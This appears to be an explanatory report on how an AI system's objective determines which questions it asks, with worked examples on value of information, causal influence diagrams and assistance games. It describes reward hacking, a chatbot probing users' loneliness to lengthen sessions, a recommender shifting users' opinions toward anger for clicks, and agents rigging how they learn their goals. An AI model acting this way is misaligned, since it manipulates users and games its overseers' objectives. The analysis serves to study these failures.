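# How an AI system's objective shapes what it tries to learn, and when its curiosity serves engagement instead of the user

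## What it means for an AI system to seek information

Some AI systems seek information themselves. A chatbot can ask its user a question, and a research agent can run a search or an experiment. The system doesn't have time to investigate everything, so it has to choose. Its choice depends on its *objective*, or optimisation target, which is the quantity that training or planning pushes it to increase.

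When a user tells a workout-planning chatbot that they want to start running, it might ask whether they have ever injured a knee. If they have, the chatbot would change the plan to include less running at first, more cycling, and perhaps a visit to a physiotherapist. If it instead asks what crossing a first finish line would feel like, and produces the same plan whatever the user replies, the question only gets the user to send another message.

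Both questions look like curiosity. Below, *curiosity* means observable information-seeking behaviour, with no claim about an inner state. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) also makes no such claim, but it defines curiosity more narrowly. It counts a question as curious if the question opens up a gap in understanding, an assumption or an alternative. It puts offers such as "Would you like me to continue?" in a separate class, engagement maintenance. The knee question would probably fall into another class, requests for context that a model needs to do its task, and so would not count as curious.

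*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) defines curiosity more strictly, by how a system works internally. A curious agent must have a model of how its environment responds, improve that model from what it observes, choose actions by how much it expects them to improve the model, and retain the improvement after the current context is gone. The paper argues that today's agents built on language models fail this test because they vary what they try while the underlying network stays fixed. This definition is defensible, but it would exclude most of the behaviour at issue here. A chatbot that meets none of these conditions can still ask thousands of people a day about their health, and we would still need to explain why.

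### Agents, beliefs and rewards

An *agent* is a system that acts and then observes what happens. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a loop: the agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation, and the agent chooses its next action based on the history so far. An action can be a message as well as a joystick move. In the paper's dialogue example, the agent opens with "How can I help you?", the other party asks how to replace a light bulb, and the agent may then ask about the wattage. Asking and searching are also actions, and they have drawbacks, even if they only try the user's patience a little.

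An agent rarely knows everything relevant to its choice, so the theory represents its *beliefs* as probabilities. The fitness chatbot might put the chance that its user has an old knee injury at 20% before asking, and close to 100% after the user says yes. A real language model need not store such a number, but the description is useful if the model chooses roughly as though it did. A *reward* is a number that scores what follows an action, and the objective is usually the expected total reward over time. The designer chooses what earns reward, and the mathematics doesn't require it to reflect anyone's welfare. The same chatbot could earn a point for every week its user trains without injury, or for every message its user sends.

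*Reinforcement learning* is a way of training on such scores. The system tries actions, the training procedure scores the results, and an update makes the actions that scored well more likely in similar situations. Unlike learning from worked examples, this doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer. For a chatbot, the action may be a whole reply, and the score may come from a user's thumbs-up, a second model that rates the reply, or a program that checks whether code runs. The update doesn't depend on the designer's reasons for the score, so if replies that end in a question score higher, they become more common even if nobody intended that.

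A system that learns this way has to balance *exploitation*, taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, against *exploration*, trying something else in case it turns out better. Lu and colleagues use the example of an agent that tosses one coin at a time from a set with unknown biases. Suppose that each head pays a dollar. A coin that has landed heads six times in ten is a decent bet, while an untried coin may be better or worse, and the agent can only find out by tossing it. The crudest way to explore is to ignore the estimates every so often and pick a coin at random. A more careful agent works out which toss would help it earn more later. This is *directed information-seeking*, which means choosing questions, searches or experiments based on how their answers would help achieve the objective.

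Information theory measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has one bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, because its tosses are a little easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none. The chatbot's 20% belief about the knee leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and an honest yes or no removes all of it. Some uncertainty remains however much an agent learns. Even if it knows that a coin is fair, it still has one bit of uncertainty about the next toss. The expected drop in entropy from an observation is its *information gain*, which some designers use as a reward in its own right.

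Entropy doesn't measure how useful a fact is. If the chatbot has no idea whether its user prefers cats or dogs, finding out would give it one bit of information, more than it can expect to learn about the knee. Lu and colleagues quote the decision theorist Ronald Howard, who remarked in 1966 that if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information. Lu and colleagues point out that most agents seek information to gain reward, not for its own sake.

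### What the objective determines

The objective determines which facts the agent has reason to seek. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, observe that every agent that explores does so to learn about some particular target, and that gathering immaterial information very efficiently is of little use to the designer. The *learning target* is the body of knowledge that the agent explores to acquire. If the workout planner is rewarded for safe progress, the target includes the state of the user's knees. If it is rewarded for messages per session, the target becomes whatever predicts that this user will keep typing, and the knees matter only as a topic of conversation. The *value of information* is how much the best achievable expected score rises if the agent knows a fact before it acts. The same fact about the same user can therefore have high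 value under one objective and none under the other.

An AI system's designer also has to decide how much effort to put into seeking information. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of learning to play Go using only a mobile phone's hardware. Perfect play is more or less out of reach, and a sensible designer may settle for a small fraction of that performance because it is far easier to learn. Asking questions involves a similar trade-off. If a system is rewarded for good plans, questions stop being worthwhile once further answers would hardly change the plan, because each one uses up a turn and some of the user's goodwill. But a system rewarded for the number of turns gains from every question, since each one adds a turn.

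An AI system that seeks information from people, by asking questions or showing suggestions, may also change their opinions, and the new opinions may earn the system a higher score than the old ones. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a recommender that earns reward from clicks, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Knowing a user's opinions helps the recommender pick posts. But the posts also affect the opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so a path runs from the system's decision, through the user's opinions, to the reward. The paper proves that an incentive to change a variable for the sake of the score, called a *control incentive*, can arise exactly when such a path exists. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, the recommender may gain by showing posts that provoke emotion.

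They propose changing what the system is rewarded for. A separately trained model predicts which posts the user would have clicked on with their original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for those predicted clicks instead of the real ones. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to find posts the user likes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and that its conclusions depend on the arrows being correct.

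### An answer to use, or a reward for asking

Some AI systems ask questions because the reply will improve what they do next. Others ask because their objective rewards the question itself or the extra turn it produces. We can say the first kind of system "wants an answer" if we mean only that the reply changes its later choices and that asking raises its score through those changes. The second kind need not use the reply, and it may even score higher by leaving the matter open, because it can then ask another question.

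In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small language model to ask clarifying questions about incomplete bug reports before a separate coding agent tried to fix the bugs. Rewarding the model for each bug fixed would have meant running the coding agent from start to finish for every set of questions, which was too expensive, so they scored the questions themselves. One of the things they rewarded was answerability, meaning that the answer appeared in the complete bug report, which a simulated user relied on to reply. A question about something the model has already been told earns full marks for answerability but yields no information. They report that without a penalty for redundancy, the model turned stated facts into questions. Given a report that a build fails with exit code 1, it would ask what exit code the build returns.

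When a model trained with that penalty and the rest of the reward asked the questions, the coding agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs, compared with 22.4% when nobody asked anything and 41.6% when the agent had the complete report from the start. With questions from GPT-5, a much larger model, the agent fixed 35.6%, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per bug and the trained model asked 3.0. When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, the resulting model still asked 2.5 questions per bug, but the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. On one bug, every question GPT-5 asked was unanswerable, and the model trained with the full reward asked none. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of the penalties and do not claim that the model had learned when not to ask. Still, a reward based only on the number of questions would have trained the model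 to ask some anyway.

A model can learn to ask needless questions even when nobody sets out to reward questions. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to write human-like conversation, with a small language model as judge. The tricks that exploited the judge included superfluous clarifying questions, overlong replies and word-for-word repetition. *InfoPO* (2026), which trains agents with an information reward, raises a related possibility to test for, which it calls "open-question reward hacking". If the reward depends on how far the user's reply shifts the agent's next action, a vague "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long answer and score well while collecting nothing the task needs.

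We often can't tell from a single transcript whether an AI system asked a question to get information or for some other reason, because the words can be identical. We can learn more by giving the system the fact beforehand and seeing whether it still asks, or by changing the user's answer and seeing whether the system's later behavior changes.

### Proxies, operators and users

Designers can seldom measure what they care about directly, so they use a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in that tends to move with it. The proxy may stop doing so once a system optimises it hard. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to write critiques. An early version of its reward measured how much of the human critics' feedback the model's critiques covered. The model learned to write a great many critiques, and its training reward rose while its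 benchmark results got worse.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports a large gap between a proxy reward and the true reward. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions for a model taking a multiple-choice test, and the proxy favoured consistency with any answer already in the conversation, right or wrong. The highest-scoring instructions, which told the model to copy the earlier answer and ignore requests to think again, earned 0.86 on the proxy and 0.40 on the true reward. The optimiser's settings for that run included a suggestion to hack, so the result is weak evidence of how often such gaps arise without one.

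An *engagement metric* is a measure of use, such as clicks, session length, number of turns or return visits. The *operator*, the company that deploys a system, chooses the metric, and the *user* is the person who talks to the system. Anthropic also treats operators and users as separate parties in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, and it wants the models to benefit both. Much of the time, the operator's and user's interests don't conflict. People go back to a workout planner that works for them, so return visits are some evidence that it helps, and asking about an injured knee serves both the user and the operator.

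Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how what users engage with can differ from what they want, even when the operator means well. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, though the guest may not want any more. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. In their model of an online platform, the user has an impulsive self, which goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals, and a reflective self, whose judgement counts as what the user really wants. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still has something to gain from staying, and a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless.

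If p is zero, longer sessions mean a higher q and a happier user, so session length is a good guide. If p is above zero, sessions can also lengthen because p went up, and the operator sees a longer session either way. Under these assumptions, a user who has already had enough stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which is one item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) also models the people who make the content. If all users are alike and initially have something to gain from the content, optimising for engagement leaves them strictly worse off than random recommendations would, because creators add attention-grabbing tricks until the benefit to the user drops to zero. With two types of user, either approach can leave users better off. Both models describe feeds of posts, so neither exactly fits a chatbot that writes its own hooks for one person at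 a time, but the concern still applies. In this report, *engagement-bent curiosity* means curiosity-like behaviour whose content or timing is determined by an engagement metric rather than by the user's interests.

The evidence on whether AI systems behave this way includes proofs about ideal agents, simulations with artificial users, training experiments, tests of working agents, field data from products built for engagement, records of real conversations, and experiments on how people respond.

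## Theory: which facts are worth learning under a given objective

The chatbot that asks about an old knee injury gains something from the reply because the reply can change its plan. In 1966, the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined a way to measure that gain. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one uncertain fact before a decision, and worked out how much better the decision would turn out on average. Howard measured the gain in money, but for an AI system the unit is whatever its objective counts.

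Suppose that a system has to choose an action a, and that its score U depends both on the action and on some facts it doesn't know. Call one of these facts X. If the system acts now, the best it can do is take the action with the highest expected score. If it learns X first, it can take the best action for each value x that X might turn out to have. The value of information is the difference between the two:

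VOI(X) = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U | a, x] − maxₐ E[U | a]

P(x) is the probability the system assigns to x before it asks, and E[U | a, x] is the expected score of action a when X equals x. In the first term, the system chooses its action after hearing the answer, while in the second it chooses before.

For an ideal agent, this quantity is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. An agent that hears the answer can still take the action it would have taken anyway, and on average that action does exactly as well as it would have without the answer. So the first term is at least as large as the second, and it is strictly larger only if some possible answer would make a different action better.

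The proof assumes that the answer is free, that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, and that getting the answer changes nothing except those beliefs. The last assumption fails if the user finds the question intrusive and leaves. The proof also concerns only the agent's own score. If a system's objective is minutes of use, free information never lowers the minutes it can expect, whether those minutes help or harm the user.

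### One question, three objectives

Suppose an assistant may ask one question of a user who wants to get fit. It estimates a 30% chance that the user has an injured knee and a 40% chance that the user is lonely, and it has no idea whether the user's house number is odd or even. The three facts are independent, and the user will answer truthfully.

The first objective is user benefit. Recommending running scores 10 if the knee is healthy and −10 if it is injured, and recommending swimming scores 4 either way. If the assistant doesn't ask about the knee, running has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, the same as swimming. If it asks, it can recommend running when the knee is healthy and swimming when it is injured, which raises the expected score to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The question is therefore worth 4.2 points. The other two questions are worth nothing, because neither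 answer would change the recommendation.

Now suppose the objective is extra minutes of conversation. Talking about the user's family adds 12 minutes if the user is lonely and none otherwise, while a quiz adds 5 minutes for anyone. With a 0.4 chance that the user is lonely, the assistant expects 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 minutes from family talk, so without asking, it offers the quiz and gets 5. If it asks whether the user is lonely, it can bring up family with lonely users and offer everyone else the quiz, for an average of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8 minutes. This question is worth 2.8 minutes, and the knee question is now worth nothing.

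An assistant rewarded only for information gain would ask about the house number, because that fact has even odds and so carries one bit, compared with 0.97 bits for loneliness and 0.88 for the knee.

| Question | User benefit (points) | Extra minutes | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is your knee injured? | **4.2** | 0 | 0.88 |
| Are you lonely? | 0 | **2.8** | 0.97 |
| Is your house number odd? | 0 | 0 | **1.00** |

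An assistant with the same beliefs about the same person asks a different question under each objective. This can happen without any change in how inquisitive it is, and without anyone telling it that loneliness is a good subject to ask about.

Real cases are less clear-cut than this example. If a lonely user would do better in a running club than running alone, loneliness would also affect the user-benefit score, and an assistant built to help would have reason to ask about it. The subject of a question is therefore only weak evidence of the assistant's objective. How the assistant uses the answer is better evidence, since an assistant built to help would suggest a club, while one built for engagement would ask about the user's family.

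The question about the knee is also not worth most when the assistant is most uncertain. Uncertainty is highest when the chance of injury is 50%, but the question is worth only 3 points there because swimming is already clearly the better choice. It is worth most at 30%, where running and swimming are equally good and the answer is most likely to matter. At 5% it is worth 0.7 points. An assistant that serves the user well would therefore skip many questions whose answers it doesn't know.

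An unreliable answer is worth less than a reliable one. Suppose that users describe their knee correctly only four times in five, whether or not it is injured. Someone who reports a healthy knee then has about a 10% chance of having an injured one, and someone who reports an injury has a 63% chance. The assistant should still follow the answer, but its expected score is 6.52, and the question is worth 2.52 points instead of 4.2. If asking also used up 3 points' worth of the user's patience, the assistant would do better not to ask.

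Under the minutes objective, the user's losses count only if they make the user leave early. Suppose a user would rather spend every extra minute doing something else, and loses one point for each. The assistant's question about loneliness raises the expected length of the conversation from 5 minutes to 7.8, so this user loses 2.8 points on average. Good's theorem still holds, because asking improves the assistant's expected result under its own objective, but the user would have been better off with an assistant that knew less.

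### Finding valuable facts in a diagram

The formula requires probabilities and scores that nobody has for a chatbot's conversation with a real person. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains how to get part of the answer without them. A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows that run from cause to effect. One node is the agent's decision, one or more are utilities (the quantities that the objective adds up), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from a fact into the decision means that the agent observes the fact before deciding.

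Their running example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its objective. Fitness depends on the recommendation and on how active the user is. The system can't measure activity directly, but it sees a step count from a fitness tracker. A program also estimates walking distance from the step count alone. Knowing the user's true activity would help, and the step count helps because activity affects it. The walking estimate adds nothing once the system has the step count.

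The general rule behind these judgements is *d-separation*, a test of whether one variable can tell you anything about another, given what you already know. You trace each path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and check the nodes along it. There are three patterns:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information gets through unless you already know B. Activity affects the step count, which determines the walking estimate. Once you know the step count, the estimate can't tell you anything more about activity.
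- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also gets through unless you know B. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, so the step count is a clue to fitness as long as activity is unknown.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is closed until you learn B or one of its effects. A burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm, and normally neither tells you about the other. But if you know that the alarm went off, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

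If every path between two variables is closed, they are d-separated. Otherwise they are d-connected.

A fact that isn't an effect of the decision can be worth learning if and only if it is d-connected to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Effects of the decision are excluded because the agent would have to decide before it could learn them. Other researchers had already proved that a d-separated fact is always worthless. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the converse: for any such d-connected fact, some probabilities and utilities make it valuable.

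We can sort the fitness assistant's three questions this way. Only the knee has an arrow to the utility when the utility is user benefit, and only loneliness does when it is minutes of use. The house number isn't connected to anything in either diagram.

If the arrows in the diagram are right, a designer can rely on a fact with no open path being worthless, whatever the numbers are. An open path shows only that an incentive to learn the fact is possible, and the designer needs the numbers to find out whether it exists. For example, if swimming scored 11 instead of 4, it would beat running even for a user with a healthy knee. Asking about the knee would then be worth nothing, although the diagram would still have an arrow from the knee to the utility.

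A fact can also influence a system's decisions even when learning it would not help the system meet its objective. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical, race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. If the model is given the school, learning the applicant's race as well would not improve its predictions, yet they can still depend on race through the school. If the university withholds the school, that dependence disappears, but learning the applicant's race would then improve the predictions.

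Chatbots could be in a similar position. If the time and tone of messages already show that a user is lonely, a system optimised for minutes of use can act on that without asking anything. Counting its questions would then understate how much its behaviour depends on the user's loneliness. If the operator hides the time and tone from the system, asking the user directly becomes more useful.

### Opinions worth knowing and worth changing

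A chatbot's questions may change a user's opinions, though they don't change the user's knee. Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the recommender rewarded for clicks therefore has separate nodes for the user's original opinions, which the recommender sees through a model, and the influenced opinions that the user holds after seeing the posts. The original opinions pass the test for value of information because an open path runs from them through the influenced opinions to the clicks. The recommender's control incentive is on the influenced opinions.

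Everitt and colleagues distinguish a control incentive from *value of control*, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from being able to set it. The user's original opinions have value of control, since a recommender could get more clicks if its users had started with more convenient views. But there is no control incentive on those opinions, because the posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them. To test for a control incentive, we imagine that the recommender chooses one set of posts, which can shape the user's opinions, while clicks are counted on another set that stays fixed. If the choice of the first set would still change the expected clicks, the recommender has an incentive to shape opinions.

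This can change what a recommender does. In a hypothetical example, a recommender chooses once between showing a user two weeks of calm posts and two weeks of angry posts, at 100 posts a week. Calm posts get 20 clicks each week. Angry posts get 15 clicks in the first week and 30 in the second, because the first week made the user angrier. The angry posts get 45 clicks in total and the calm posts get 40, so a recommender rewarded for clicks picks the angry posts, even though the user initially preferred calm ones.

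Everitt and colleagues' redesign, which rewards clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, reverses the choice. With those opinions, the user would have clicked on 15 angry posts a week, so the angry fortnight now scores 30 and the calm one still scores 40. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts. They suggest one way to do this is to train the prediction model on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

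By the same criterion, the redesign removes the recommender's incentive to learn the user's real opinions as well as its incentive to change them. The recommender observes a model of those opinions, and its reward is calculated from that model. Once it has the model, the user's real opinions are d-separated from the reward. If the model wrongly represents a user as loving football, the recommender loses no reward by showing football posts and has no reason to ask, so someone else has to keep the model accurate.

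The model's training data is a further problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies commonly train such models on past clicks by people whose opinions had already changed in response to recommendations. In the invented example, the logs would include users who click on more angry posts after a week of seeing them. A model trained on those logs could predict 15 clicks and then 30, and the system would again choose two weeks of angry posts.

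The original diagram doesn't show this problem, because its arrows connect the user's opinions, the posts and the clicks but leave out how each of these comes to depend on the others. To show that, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of nodes, which represent how users react to posts, how the system calculates predicted clicks (the reward), and the recommender's policy. If the prediction model learns from past clicks, an arrow runs from users' reactions to the reward calculation, and another from there to the policy. The recommender would then adapt to the way its posts change people, which the redesign was supposed to prevent.

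They conclude that one can trust this kind of analysis only when no arrows run into any second-layer nodes other than those for decisions. For the recommender, this means that how people react to recommendations must not affect how the system calculates its reward. They also think the 2021 paper was probably written with a safer way of making the predictions in mind, and Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. But the same diagram fits both versions of the system, and only one of them is safe in the intended sense.

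The diagram can also mislead if it misidentifies the agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a common training method that uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward each action will bring. The actor relies on the critic's estimates, so together they influence the system's environment and its reward. If you draw the critic as the only agent, you would wrongly conclude from the diagram that the system has no incentive to influence either.

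Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because it would keep doing the same thing if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Likewise, a trained model whose weights no longer change usually isn't an agent, but the model together with its training process is. So if a chatbot learned in training that questions about loneliness lengthen sessions, it may keep asking them in a setting where session length no longer counts. To test whether the objective caused the questions, we would have to change how training rewards them and see whether the retrained model still asks them.

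All of these results describe optimal policies, which achieve the highest possible score on the objective. A real model may not act on an incentive that the diagram allows. It may also do harm without a control incentive, because the definition excludes side effects. For example, a chatbot that keeps people up late to increase their minutes of use makes them lose sleep, but it has no control incentive on their sleep if sleep doesn't affect those minutes.

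The 2019 and 2021 criteria also cover only a single decision, while a chatbot makes many in a conversation, each based on earlier replies. If the chatbot's whole strategy for the conversation is treated as a single choice made in advance, the control criterion still applies, but the diagram no longer shows the value of the user's third reply for choosing the fourth message.

### When the system has to find out what the user wants

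In all these examples, the designer has fixed the objective and the system is uncertain about the world. A personal assistant is often uncertain about the objective too, because it is supposed to do what its user wants and the user hasn't fully explained what that is. An *assistance game* models this situation. A human and an assistant receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, and the assistant has to infer them from what the human says and does.

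*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version of the assistance game that a human and an AI assistant play over many rounds. In each round, the human acts on a preference that the assistant can't see, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant finds out how well its response did, but only the human can work out how well another response would have done, because that depends on the hidden preference. This gap is the assistant's reason for asking the human questions or watching what they do.

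*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares an assistant of this kind with a two-part system, in which one part learns what the human wants and the other acts on the result. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't ask her yet. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it first, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. The two-part system can't form this plan, because its learning part has to finish before its acting part starts.

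The value-of-information formula gives the same result. Suppose the robot thinks the right filling has a 50% chance of being apple, 30% blueberry and 20% cherry, and that it scores 1 for the right filling and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing apple would score 0.5 on average and knowing the answer would score 1, so the question is worth 0.5. The answer wouldn't change how the robot makes the crust, so it loses nothing by making the crust before it asks.

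In Shah's second example, a household robot built on the two-part plan starts by asking when you like to have dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour you would paint your house, and then where you would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer gives it information about your preferences, and nothing in its learning part indicates that the last two won't come up. An assistant that learns and plans together asks only about preferences that bear on what it may soon have to do, so it can put off the question about aliens until there is some sign of them.

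This assistant would sometimes act without asking. Shah suggests that if it sees you getting out flour and apples, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A question would only interrupt you, because the assistant can already see the answer.

Many developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this training discourages clarifying questions if people rate each reply on its own. This is plausible because a question mostly improves the next reply, which the rater hasn't seen. An incomplete answer that looks helpful may get a higher rating than a question that would have led to a better answer. The way a developer scores conversations can therefore produce too few questions as well as too many.

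Assistance games support a fairly narrow conclusion. Shah told the podcast that the paper describes optimal agents mathematically and leaves aside how to build them. The games also assume that the assistant's reward is the user's own, whereas a deployed chatbot's reward is a proxy such as ratings or return visits. If we replaced the user's reward with minutes of use, the same mixture of learning and planning would lead the assistant to ask the loneliness question when it would add the most minutes, and to skip every question that didn't help prolong the session.

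### Asking questions to get an easier goal

A system that learns its goal by asking can also choose its questions so that the answers give it a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and will adopt whichever one the parent names. The child will get a reward of 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor, because the example assumes it is easier to succeed as a banker.

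If the parents agree, asking either of them tells the child something that was already settled. But suppose the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and a child trying to maximise reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions can push the expected result in one direction. They call a process *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter, so that asking only reveals those facts.

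They also built the story as a small grid in which a simulated agent learns by trial and error. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent consults a parent by walking to their square, and the first parent it reaches sets its goal. The researchers compared it with a second agent whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her.

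When the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the second agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The first agent walks to the mother, hears an answer it could have predicted, and walks back for the money, earning 9.5. The trip lowers its score whichever career is right, but it goes because only an answer it has received can settle its goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this a pointless question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model similarly asked about facts already in the bug report. In both cases, the objective rewarded getting an answer that added no information.

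When both parents would say doctor, the first agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, and going straight for the money earns 4.9 by that mixed goal. If it asked, the best it could do would be to collect the stethoscope, which would earn less than 1. The first agent earns −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it, while the second agent collects the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

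Good's theorem doesn't apply here, even though the agent gives up useful information that takes only a few steps to get. The theorem assumes that an answer changes only the agent's beliefs, but here the answer also replaces the score that the agent is trying to raise. When an answer can do that, an agent can meet its own objective better if it doesn't know what its user wants, or if it asks only the person who will give the convenient answer.

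Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't shift its result on average, but this weaker property isn't enough. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it is rewarded for, so the swap doesn't count as rigging. The agent makes the swap because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

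A milder case occurs in the grid when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Neither parent is then more likely to name the easy career, so the first agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to earn 5.2, measured by the goal he gives it. If the mother is right, it actually averages 2.45, because it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. The second agent walks the extra distance to the mother and earns 5.0.

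The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent hadn't interfered. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write something easy in it. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by putting its own note in the envelope. The second agent on the grid works this way, since its goal is what the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed plan of going to ask her.

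The remedy requires the designer to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. It also conflicts with people's desire to correct an assistant as they go. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable. A chatbot that takes its goal from whatever its user says next fits that description. If its reward depends on meeting that goal, it could gain from asking "You'd like to keep this simple, wouldn't you?" instead of asking what the user wants.

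## Theory: objectives that reward information itself

An assistant rewarded for user benefit asks only questions whose answers could change its advice. Some designers instead reward the system for gaining information, often because task rewards come too rarely for it to learn from. Bachman and Sordoni (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, combined task rewards with simple rewards related to information gain. They found that the information rewards could improve an agent's performance on the task even though they took no account of the task. A designer who rewards information still has to decide what the information should be about.

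### Information about what?

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about some unknown quantity. If we call the unknown quantity Y, the expected information gain from an action a is:

EIG(a; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | o)]

H(Y) is the entropy of the agent's current beliefs about Y, and o is what the agent observes after taking the action. The second term averages the remaining entropy over all the observations the agent thinks it might make.

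In the earlier knee example, a reliable answer yields 0.88 bits of information, while one that is right 80% of the time yields 0.24 bits on average. When the answer is less reliable, a report of an injury raises the agent's uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.95 bits, because it moves the chance of injury closer to 50%.

The average information gain over all possible answers can't be negative if the agent updates its beliefs correctly, but language models don't always update correctly. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that a model that searches for evidence can become less certain after reading a misleading document.

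Another way to score an answer is by how far it moves the agent's beliefs, measured by relative entropy, or KL divergence. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines the reward of a knowledge-seeking agent this way. A report of an injured knee then scores 0.34 bits and a report of a healthy one scores 0.17. The average is again 0.24 bits, so both measures rank questions the same way, but with this one the agent never loses reward when an answer leaves it less certain.

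Both measures require a choice of Y. Asking whether a user's house number is odd yields one bit if Y is everything about the user, but nothing if Y is which exercise would suit them. A designer can try to avoid choosing by making Y as broad as possible, so that the agent seeks information about which of all possible worlds it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of theoretical agents, notes that knowledge is then an objective quantity only once somebody has chosen a model class (the list of worlds the agent considers possible) and a prior (the probability it initially gives each one). If every world on the list makes the same predictions about users' health, the agent gets no reward for asking about it.

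### Prediction error and learning progress

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two rewards that don't require a list of possible worlds. In both, the agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next. One reward is for *prediction error*, which is how wrong the model's predictions are, and the other is for *learning progress*, which is how much they improve.

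These rewards can lead to very different behaviour. Imagine an agent that can watch any of four screens:

| What the screen shows | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain about how the screen works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock the agent already understands | None | None | None |
| Tosses of a coin the agent knows is fair | High forever | None | None |
| A new repeating pattern | High, then none | High, then none | High, then none |
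| A code too complex for the agent's model | High forever | None | Positive for an ideal reasoner |

An agent rewarded for prediction error ends up watching the coin or the code. Researchers later demonstrated this weakness with a noisy television in a simulated maze. An agent rewarded for learning progress watches the pattern until it has learned it and then moves on. But it also abandons the code, even if a better model could have cracked it. If its model forgets old patterns, the agent can earn the same reward again by relearning them.

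Neither reward has a built-in connection to what a user needs. A chatbot rewarded for prediction error could earn a high reward by repeatedly asking its user to pick a random number. One rewarded for learning progress would drop that question, but it might ask about the user's taste in films for as long as its guesses kept improving.

### What to seek and what to keep

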